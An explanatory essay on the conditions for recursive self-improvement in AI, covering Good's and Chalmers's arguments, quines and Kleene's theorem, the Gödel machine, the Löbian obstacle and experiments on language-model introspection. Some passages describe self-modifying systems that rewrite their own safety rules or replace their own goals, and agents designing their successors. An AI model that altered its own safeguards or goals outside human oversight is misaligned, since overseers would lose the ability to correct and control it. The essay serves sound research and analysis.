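# Conditions for recursive self-improvement in AI: self-models, improvement landscapes and the cost of self-modification

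## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would it require?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself, which then helps produce one that is better still. A program that rewrites itself once to run faster has improved itself, but the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, counts this as recursive only if the change also makes the program better at making improvements. By that test, human progress is not recursive self-improvement, because people have accumulated knowledge for fifty thousand years with the same brains.

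Philosophers and computer scientists discussed recursive self-improvement for decades before any machine could attempt it. Parts of the process are now routine. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that several leading AI companies report that AI writes most of their new code. Yet as of October 2026, no company had disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

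### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could design a better machine than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this proviso, though Vinge kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive before the twentieth century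 ended.

These premises support only one step, from the first ultraintelligent machine to a better one. An intelligence explosion requires many steps, and Good's definition doesn't specify how large each step would be or how much work it would need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI", defined it in a 1999 mailing-list message as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes able to build nanotechnology. Unlike Good's machine, which builds other machines, a seed AI edits itself, so it has to understand what it is editing.

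Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement either to die out or to run away. He thought anything in between would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", as quoted in the Alignment Forum entry. The economist Robin Hanson expected many improvements to accumulate slowly, with no sharp break. Both positions depend on how quickly returns diminish, and neither man had a self-improving system in which to measure this.

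### Chalmers's argument by induction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates Good's argument in a way that shows where it could fail. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The disputed step is from AI+ to AI++.

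Chalmers argues by mathematical induction, which proves a first case and then a rule that carries each case to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be whoever built it. The first case is that AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some margin. The rule is that any system in the sequence can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin. If the margin is a ratio, the gains compound, so 49 generations at 10 per cent each raise intelligence more than a hundredfold.

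The rule rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings proportionately more capacity to design intelligence. Chalmers names several ways in which it may fail. There may be a ceiling on intelligence. Humans may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Intelligence may correlate poorly with design ability, so that a more intelligent system is no better at design. Or returns may diminish, with a gain of 10 per cent leading to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that last case, every generation is better than its parent and the sequence never stops, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

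Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. His main reply is an intuition that modest gains in ability tend to produce disproportionately large breakthroughs. In 2010 there was little evidence to test that guess against.

The argument still works if the thesis holds only within one family of designs, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. It also does not depend on a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers substitutes any capacity that grows along with the ability to build systems that have more of it, such as programming ability, and then asks whether other capacities would rise with it. They might not, since a system could become a superb programmer and remain a mediocre scientist. Disasters, shortages or a decision to stop could also interrupt the sequence. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will,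 in people or in the machines.

### How a language model is trained and run

Neither Good nor Chalmers had a particular kind of machine in mind. Most of the current debate is about large language models, which, unlike Yudkowsky's seed AI, are not written line by line.

A language model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. Training begins with random weights. A training program runs passages of text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text. Developers call this stage pretraining.

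Developers make that model useful by training it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a test such as whether code runs correctly.

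After training, the weights normally stay fixed. To run the model, a computer feeds it some text, picks a next token according to the computed probabilities, adds that token to the text and repeats. Modern models often write long stretches of reasoning this way before they answer. Training and running a model both use computing power, or "compute". Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency.

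*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a model in a loop that observes a situation, acts with its tools, looks at the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A model that produces one reply and stops is not an agent under this definition. The harness is everything around the model that makes the loop possible: instructions, tools, memory and control code.

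### What a system can change

"Self-improvement" covers changes at four levels. The smallest change is to a single answer, which the model drafts, criticises and revises. Its weights stay the same, so the benefit ends with the task. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, cite an influential finding that models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

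Changes to the harness last longer. An agent can rewrite its own instructions, add a tool or store a lesson in memory, and the change carries over to later tasks. Because a harness is readable text and code, editing it is the closest thing in current practice to a seed AI editing its own source code.

A system can also help change its weights by generating examples or scores for its own further training. These changes persist in the model, but they can be no better than the examples or scores used to produce them. Test-time training falls between changing the harness and changing the weights. It adjusts the weights during use and typically keeps the adjustment for one session.

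The broadest target for self-improvement is the whole research process that produces the next model, usually with people still involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave agents built on its model Claude the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

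Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the standard it is scored against. Nearly all the work they survey is bounded, and in most of it an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcome. The published experiments are therefore much less informative about open-ended RSI than about bounded refinement.

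### Four claims under one name

People who disagree about whether RSI has begun often define it differently. In a note for the evaluation organisation METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to full autonomy. Anthropic's essay uses the last definition, under which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Jack Clark, who co-wrote that essay, has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies merely become more productive at a compounding rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a broad definition that includes even cases where people do almost all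 the work and the gains soon fizzle out.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the quarrel by pulling apart the claims underneath it.

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback exists | What a technology produces today helps to improve it tomorrow |
| AI research is automatable | AI can make technical advances on its own at least as well as human researchers, at equal cost |
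| Acceleration sustains itself | AI is enough to speed up its own progress, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs |
| Capability becomes infinite | Capability passes every finite level before some definite date |

Few dispute that feedback exists, since engineers have long used computers to design computers. Automation is a much stronger claim, but even full automation does not guarantee acceleration. If AI replaced every researcher at a company tomorrow, progress would still slow if good ideas became harder to find faster than the AI became better at finding them, or if experiments had to wait for scarce chips. Good overlooked this case when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, because the definition holds human labour constant rather than removing it. Cunningham and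 colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback in 2026 was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but was growing stronger, and they do not rule out its crossing the threshold soon.

Growth can accelerate forever without capability ever becoming infinite. If capability grows by 10 per cent one year, 20 per cent the next, then 30 per cent, and so on, it outgrows any exponential but is still finite on every date. In 1996 Yudkowsky sketched how it could reach infinity in a finite time. If AI designers need two years to double their own speed, the faster designers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This requires the time per doubling to shrink towards zero, which is physically impossible. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, researchers who use such equations typically expect them to fail before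 the date when they reach infinity, though the equations may still describe a long stretch of growth before then.

### One cycle of improvement

In each round of recursive self-improvement, a system, or a team of people and systems, proposes a change. For the process to continue, the change has to lead to a better design, someone or something has to check that it did, and enough resources have to remain for another round.

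A system's design space, the set of all its possible versions, is large, and most available changes will do nothing or do harm. To choose changes better than chance, the system needs a self-model, a representation of its own workings that indicates what a change would do. A better design must also be within reach. The improvement landscape is the design space with a performance score attached to each design, and a system may sit at a local optimum, where no single available change helps although better designs exist elsewhere. Finally, each improvement must be worth more than the resources spent finding and verifying it. Verification, by test or proof, can make mistakes, and a harmful change that passes becomes the foundation for the next round.

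A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that tests are accurate, a fraction *p* of proposed changes are real improvements, each proposal costs *c* to make and test, and an improvement is worth *g*. On average, finding one improvement then takes 1/*p* attempts and costs *c*/*p*, so the search pays for itself only if *g* is greater than *c*/*p*. At $100 an attempt and one success in fifty, an improvement costs $5,000. A self-model that raises the success rate to one in five reduces that to $500, as does a test that cuts the cost of each attempt to $10.

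Strength in one condition can therefore compensate for weakness in another, up to a point. Biological evolution had no foresight but still produced human intelligence, by running an immense number of trials over a very long time. But at a local optimum, *p* is zero for every change within reach, so reducing the resources each test takes does not help. The easy improvements are also made first, which lowers *p* in later rounds, though the improved system may predict better or need fewer resources for testing. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to assuming that these gains keep up with the decline in *p*.

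## Can a system contain an accurate model of itself?

A self-model helps more proposed changes succeed only if it is accurate, and an old argument gives reason to doubt that it can be. A complete model held inside the system it describes would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss a broader form of this problem in *Embedded Agency*. An agent that is part of the world has to use models small enough to fit inside that world, and has to reason about itself as one more physical thing in it.

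The regress rules out literal copies. No text can contain an exact copy of itself alongside anything else, because the copy would be shorter than the whole. But a system can use a description from which it rebuilds the rest of itself, and a program can certainly contain one.

### Programs that contain their own description

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. This line of Python is one:

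```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text between the quotation marks is a template of the whole line, with a gap at `%r`. The instruction at the end fills the gap with the template itself, including the quotation marks, and prints the result. This avoids an infinite regress because the program uses the same text both as the template and as the content that fills the gap.

The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, is far more general. Let *f* be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. Then some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does, giving the same output for the same input. If *f* turns any text *x* into a program that prints *x*, then *e* prints *e*, which makes it a quine. If *f* turns *x* into a program that counts the characters in *x*, then *e* reports its own length. In effect,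 a programmer can include "get my own source code" as a step in any program.

The proof starts by defining, for any program *u*, a program *d*(*u*) that runs *u* on *u*'s own text, treats the output as a second program, and runs that second program on the input given to *d*(*u*). Let *v* be a program that computes *f*(*d*(*u*)) from *u*, and let *e* be *d*(*v*). When *e* runs, it first runs *v* on *v*'s own text, which outputs *f*(*d*(*v*)), or *f*(*e*). It then runs *f*(*e*) on the input it was given.

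A program can also simulate itself. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply the theorem to a procedure that simulates a given program for at most *T* steps, and obtain a program that simulates itself for up to *T* steps. A step-by-step simulation of *T* steps takes at least *T* steps, so the program learns what it will do no sooner than it would by simply running.

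A complete self-description is easy to produce, but the self-model that matters for self-improvement must also predict the effects of changes to the system. A quine, for example, contains every character of its own code but has no way to predict what would happen if one of those characters changed.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann found the same two-part design while working on a different question, how a machine could make something more complex than itself. Machines generally make things simpler than themselves, yet living organisms have had descendants more complex than they were.

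He imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of elementary parts. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier, which duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller, which runs the other two in order. It also carries a blueprint of all three. The controller first has the copier duplicate the blueprint. It then has the constructor build a new machine by following one copy, attaches the other copy and releases the new machine. The automaton therefore uses its blueprint both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, just as the quine uses its template twice.

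Random damage to the blueprint can then be useful if the machine has an extra module for some other task, which the blueprint also describes. A change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change to the description of the extra module produces offspring that work differently and pass the difference on. As Zhang and colleagues recount, mutation and inheritance can then produce more sophisticated machines without a designer.

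Von Neumann concluded that there is "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", so that each machine makes a simpler one. Above that size, with the right arrangement, machines can make others more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive. He never defined this size exactly or offered a way to measure "complication", which loosely meant a machine's potential to do difficult things. Copying alone is easier. Later researchers, starting with Christopher Langton in 1984, designed much simpler patterns that reproduce themselves, but these designs gave up the constructor's ability to build anything a blueprint might describe, and with it the open-ended variation.

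Von Neumann's machine therefore needs a complete description of itself to pass on to its offspring, but it doesn't need to predict how changes to that description will turn out. Its lineage improves as living things do, through random variation and selection.

### What no self-model can do

The real limits are on prediction. Suppose a program, the predictor, could take the code of any other program and always report correctly whether it will answer "yes" or "no". Someone could then write a contrary program that gets its own source code by Kleene's method, runs the predictor on it and gives the opposite answer. If the predictor outputs "yes", the contrary program answers "no", and vice versa. The predictor is wrong about this program, so a perfect predictor cannot exist. A predictor could avoid the error by never producing an output, but then it would not always answer.

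Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It applies to self-models because a system that contains a predictor of its own behaviour, and can act against the prediction, can be a contrary program. But the argument gives only one counterexample for each predictor. It doesn't show how often a predictor would be wrong about ordinary programs, or about a system that has no reason to act against its own predictions.

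Rice's theorem bears more directly on self-improvement. It concerns any property of what a program computes, such as scoring above 90 per cent on some task, that some programs have and others lack. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. To see why, suppose a procedure could judge every possible rewrite of a system. For any program *q*, we could write a version of the system that first runs *q* to the end, discards the result and then behaves like a known improvement. This version is an improvement if *q* finishes, but it never answers anything if *q* runs forever. The procedure would therefore reveal, for every *q*, whether *q* finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any evaluator that always reaches a verdict will approve some rewrites that are not improvements or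 reject some that are.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a self-improving system only has to judge the ones it is considering. Programmers regularly prove facts about particular programs, for example that a sorting routine always returns its list in order. An evaluator can also reject every rewrite it cannot verify, which loses some improvements but lets in no failures. Or it can run each candidate for a fixed number of steps and judge its behavior, though this misses anything that goes wrong later. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, adds that the theorem depends on infinite classes of cases, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in a limited life.

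A self-model can also be much smaller than the system and still be useful. A chess program's strength rises fairly regularly with the number of moves it looks ahead, so a one-line formula that leaves out nearly everything about the program can predict how well a deeper-searching version will play before anyone builds it. A self-model doesn't have to be right most of the time either. The one that cut costs tenfold in the earlier calculation still failed on four proposals in five.

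### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a system that has a complete description of itself and accepts only changes it can prove to be worthwhile. Every part of its software is open to revision.

The machine runs on a computer for a lifetime of *T* steps. Its software has two components that share the computer's time. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. A proof searcher looks for better software.

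The proof searcher starts from a list of axioms. They specify how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the machine's initial code is, what the machine may assume about its environment, and what rewards and penalties different events bring. They also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The axioms are part of the software they describe, which is no more circular than a quine.

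One of the axioms defines the goal, a utility function *u*. In Schmidhuber's standard example, *u* is the expected sum of all rewards from the present step to step *T*, given the current state of the machine and its environment. Every step of proof search leaves less time before step *T*, so *u* automatically accounts for the time spent searching.

The searcher then generates pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite the software and a proof about that program. It does not try out proofs symbol by symbol. It runs short programs that write proofs, and the only instructions for extending a proof add axioms, valid inferences from earlier lines, or facts read directly from the machine's memory. An invalid step cannot get in, which makes checking trivial. The search stops when it has a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

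*u*(switch to the new program at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*)

If time *t* has not yet passed, the machine waits until then and transfers control to the new program. That program may overwrite any of the software, including the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, if the change scores higher under the old one.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every such switch is globally optimal, in the sense that making it has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another rewrite. The proof relies on the fact that not switching means running the current software, which keeps searching. The value of not switching therefore already includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. A rewrite has to be worth more than that, so the machine never accepts a small gain that would prevent a larger one.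 For the same reason, a proof in favour of one rewrite accounts for its effects on all later rewrites.

The theorem is correct, but its strength comes from a very strict standard for accepting changes, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever meet that standard. If the machine cannot find a proof of any target theorem, it keeps its original problem solver permanently and wastes some of its time searching. Schmidhuber accepts this, and notes that the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove from its axioms.

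Optimality is also relative to those axioms. The theorem assumes that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they misdescribe the environment, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is a good one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related objection that a proof-based agent has to assume some prior probabilities about its environment, so its proofs about that environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Schmidhuber replies to such worries that one can write axioms for uncertainty and prove things about expected values. This is true and common practice, but it still requires a source for the probabilities.

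The proof search is also slow. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length, and each additional instruction cuts a program's share by a factor equal to the number of instructions available. With ten instructions to choose from, a program 100 instructions long gets about one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the searcher's time. Schmidhuber says the slowdown of similar methods is typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He hopes that a Gödel machine, unlike those methods, would soon prove that it should speed up its own searcher, but the slow searcher has to find that first proof. For a neural network, nobody knows how to relate changes in billions of weights to rewards over the rest of the machine's life, as the target theorem would require.

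Practical descendants of the design, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite themselves but use testing instead of proof. But proof is still valuable where it is available. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that drive self-improvement, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's unaided judgement of itself at the bottom, and find that demonstrated improvement follows the same order.

### The Löbian obstacle

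Unlimited computing power would not remove every difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms and rules, that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a successor with the same policy and axioms. The argument for doing so seems simple: the successor will take only actions that the axioms prove safe, and whatever the axioms prove is true, so its actions will be safe.

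The agent cannot prove the middle step. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a system of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" about some statement, it can also prove the statement itself. Axioms that could prove this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that its own proofs are sound, and it cannot prove that a successor is safe when that safety depends on the same proofs.

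*Working through a small tiling result* gives a simple example of the problem. Someone offers a program chocolate, which it should accept, and also offers it successors, which it should accept only if they and all their successors will go on accepting chocolate. A program that behaves this way counts as good. The obvious design accepts any successor it can prove is good. To accept a copy of itself, the program would have to prove that anything it can prove good really is good. If it could prove this for a successor that refuses chocolate, then by Löb's theorem its axioms would also prove that this successor is good, although it is not. The program therefore cannot accept even an exact copy of itself.

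Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. "Tiling" refers to an agent whose design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. An agent can escape the obstacle by choosing a successor with weaker axioms, because stronger axioms can prove weaker ones sound. But then every generation can prove less than its parent, which is the opposite of self-improvement. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the problem also affects the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy, which become inconsistent when the agents in them can reason about themselves. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this.

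Researchers have found several ways around the obstacle, each with a trade-off. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless sequences of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Some such proposals face the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent is willing to put off its goal forever. *Vingean Reflection* describes later designs that avoid both problems, but does not present them as a final solution. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that may think but not act, leaving the decision to the original agent. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean barring it from changing some of its code.

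The chocolate program can get around this problem by requiring a weaker guarantee. It proves that each successor it accepts will come with its own proof of goodness when the time comes, rather than proving now that all future successors will be good. It can then accept a copy of itself. The fix is brittle, because the program still rejects a successor that accepts a proof that a proof exists in place of the proof itself. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) restricts the environment instead. Certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some convenient facts about the structure of their world.

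A more radical response is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches some positive results for such agents. One such agent chooses in advance a plan that covers every situation it might meet, so as to maximise expected utility. If it is rewarded only for its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because some plan without the modification produces the same behaviour and so has the same expected utility.

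Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out its whole plan at once. If the agent instead decides one situation at a time, they have to assume that its separate decisions fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" when the result depends so heavily on it. Their theorems also concern whether an agent keeps its properties, whereas self-improvement requires it to recognise a better successor.

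The obstacle prevents a system from giving a blanket endorsement to its own way of reasoning, and it would affect a Gödel machine whose new software had to keep approving rewrites by proof. A system can still prove some things about a rewrite, such as that a faster subroutine returns the same outputs as the old one, without having to prove its own soundness. A system that tests its successors instead avoids the obstacle but lacks the guarantee that the proof-based agent was meant to have.

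### Is introspection a threshold?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang believe these formal results point to a condition for recursive self-improvement, which they call introspection. They use the word to mean a system's ability to simulate its own workings well enough to find and correct its faults, though it more often means reporting on one's own internal states. They conjecture that a system's attempts to improve itself will stall or make it worse if this ability is below some critical level, and that each round can bring a real gain once the ability reaches that level.

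The formal model is a program with three components: a simulator, an evaluator and a modifier. The program obtains its own source code, simulates it for up to *T* steps, scores the outcome, and outputs an edited version, which then does the same. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists if all three components always finish. If the evaluator is a proof checker and the modifier is a proof searcher, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, with the same optimality theorem and impractical demand for computation.

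Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of self-edits, and that it can change any part of its code. In the proof, the program steps through every possible string of text in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts everything, until it arrives at the right one. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a program would find improvements along the way. The program can also rewrite any safety rule in its own code, so a firm guarantee of safety has to come from something outside that the program cannot alter.

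They also prove a converse. Suppose a system can write any content into any region of its own code, works out each edit for itself, and receives none of its code from outside. If it makes an edit that changes nothing, the result it must output is its entire source, so it must be able to produce a complete description of itself. Since it cannot contain a literal copy of itself, it must hold a description together with machinery to expand it, as von Neumann's automaton does.

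The theorem's assumptions exclude an agent that reads its source code from a file on a disk, because that code comes from outside the agent. Such an agent can still edit the file. Zhang and colleagues regard it as dependent on external support, and by their definition it is, but depending on a disk is no reason for improvement to stop. A system might also improve for a very long time while some of its code stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues have proved that complete and self-contained self-modification requires a complete self-description, but not that sustained improvement requires either one.

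The idea that improvement degrades below a threshold comes from a poor comparison with von Neumann's automaton. His automaton crosses the threshold by copying its blueprint without simulating what the blueprint does, and its descendants improve through random mutation. In describing von Neumann's work, Zhang and colleagues say that blind mutation produces more sophisticated machines, but they place it on the degenerating side of their own threshold.

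Zhang and colleagues also cite as evidence that language models that try to improve themselves tend to stall after a few rounds. Poor self-models could explain this, but so could other things, including "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

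Zhang and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that language models fall far short of the formal ideal, though not all their reasons hold up. A computer stores weights as finite strings of bits and can copy them exactly, which undermines their argument that weights are continuous numbers that a model can only describe approximately, with errors that build up. Their argument about size is better, because a model's weights are far too large to fit into the text it can take in at once. Even if they did fit, the model would still have to work out what billions of numbers do. Zhang and colleagues also make the empirical claim that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

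The proposed threshold in self-model accuracy, if it exists, could be sharp or gradual. Nothing in the mathematics so far implies a sharp threshold, so finding one would reveal something new about self-improving systems. A gradual threshold would mean only that more changes succeed as self-models improve.

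## What do language models know about their own workings?

Zhang and colleagues claim that language models have only patchy knowledge of themselves. Experiments can test this claim, but conversation alone cannot settle it, because models learn from text in which people describe their own minds and can produce similar descriptions of themselves whether or not those are true.

Introspection usually means reporting on one's own internal states. Much of the debate about it concerns privileged access, which is knowledge a system has about itself that an observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. A model with privileged access might judge changes to itself better than an equally capable outsider.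 If a model lacks that access, an outsider with the same records could build an equally good model of it.

### Predicting its own answers

A fair test of a model's self-knowledge compares its predictions about itself with those of a second model given the same information. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the second character, without writing the answer first. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) on records of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same records. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained a model to behave differently, its predictions tended to follow the new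 behaviour. Self-prediction failed on long outputs.

A model predicts its own answer with the same weights that would produce the answer, so it may make the prediction by running part of the same computation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this as privileged access in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent anything about itself.

Another objection is that models differ in their training data and built-in tendencies, and these differences alone could make a model better at predicting itself than another model would be. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models on judgements about language and found that similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-prediction. A model that closely resembled the target predicted it almost as well as the target predicted itself.

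In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested about ten existing models, without fine-tuning them, on 796 items called Introspect-Bench. In one task, a model predicts one of the first ten words of the answer it would write. In another, it predicts, without writing out any reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning. It also identifies which of five phrasings of a question led to one of its own answers, and writes clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word. Other models then made the same predictions about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than others predicted them, by a margin that would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

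This is the broadest case for privileged access, but the objection about similar models still applies. Every model also scored above 90 per cent on the clues, so that task barely distinguishes them. In the most striking result, GPT-5.2's quick forecasts of what it would choose after reasoning were much closer to its reasoned choices than its quick answers to the dilemmas were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models "latently have access to long-term policy behavior". But asking for a forecast may make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B supports this explanation. The forecasting prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

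Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models.

### Injecting a concept

As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can change these numbers directly without changing the text, so the text contains no evidence of the change.

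Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a pattern for "dust", he recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that has already started talking about dust can work out the answer by reading its own output.

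Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. It usually failed to report weak injections, and very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, researchers can verify only that the model detected an injection and named the concept. The model may have invented its remarks about how the thought felt.

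An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Smaller models fail this check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of answering "yes" by almost the same amount for a question about injected thoughts and for a control question whose answer was plainly "no".

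In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that came before the word, the model answered that it was intended. The answer therefore depended on the model's earlier internal state, which suggests a kind of access to that state, but altering the state was enough to make the answer wrong.

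### What the model detects

Singh and colleagues argue that Lindsey's trials cannot show whether a model detects tampering with its activations or only that something is odd, because the activations were unusual only when he had tampered with them. They added trials that left the activations untouched but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's main result, with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also classified many of the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. The models still could not tell injected thoughts from manipulated prompts when given a separate answer option for the latter. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models. They think training could probably teach models the distinction.

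In their other experiments, Singh and colleagues examined a different kind of test, in which researchers compute a label from a model's activations and ask the model to predict that label for new inputs. Earlier researchers had taken success as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the inputs alone, before the model had processed them, and these did as well as the models or better. In one case, the label measured how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned over a false statement in the prompt. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time for Llama 3 70B, compared with 46 per cent for the model itself. When the researchers used labels with no connection to the meaning of the input, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

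These classifiers undermine the label experiments but not concept injection, where the input text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues agree that concept injection tests privileged access by design. They don't call it "introspection" because they think introspection also requires a model to represent its own states as states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold could be perfectly reliable without meeting that requirement. For self-improvement, this philosophical requirement matters less than how informative a report is, and a general signal that something is odd gives little information about what has gone wrong.

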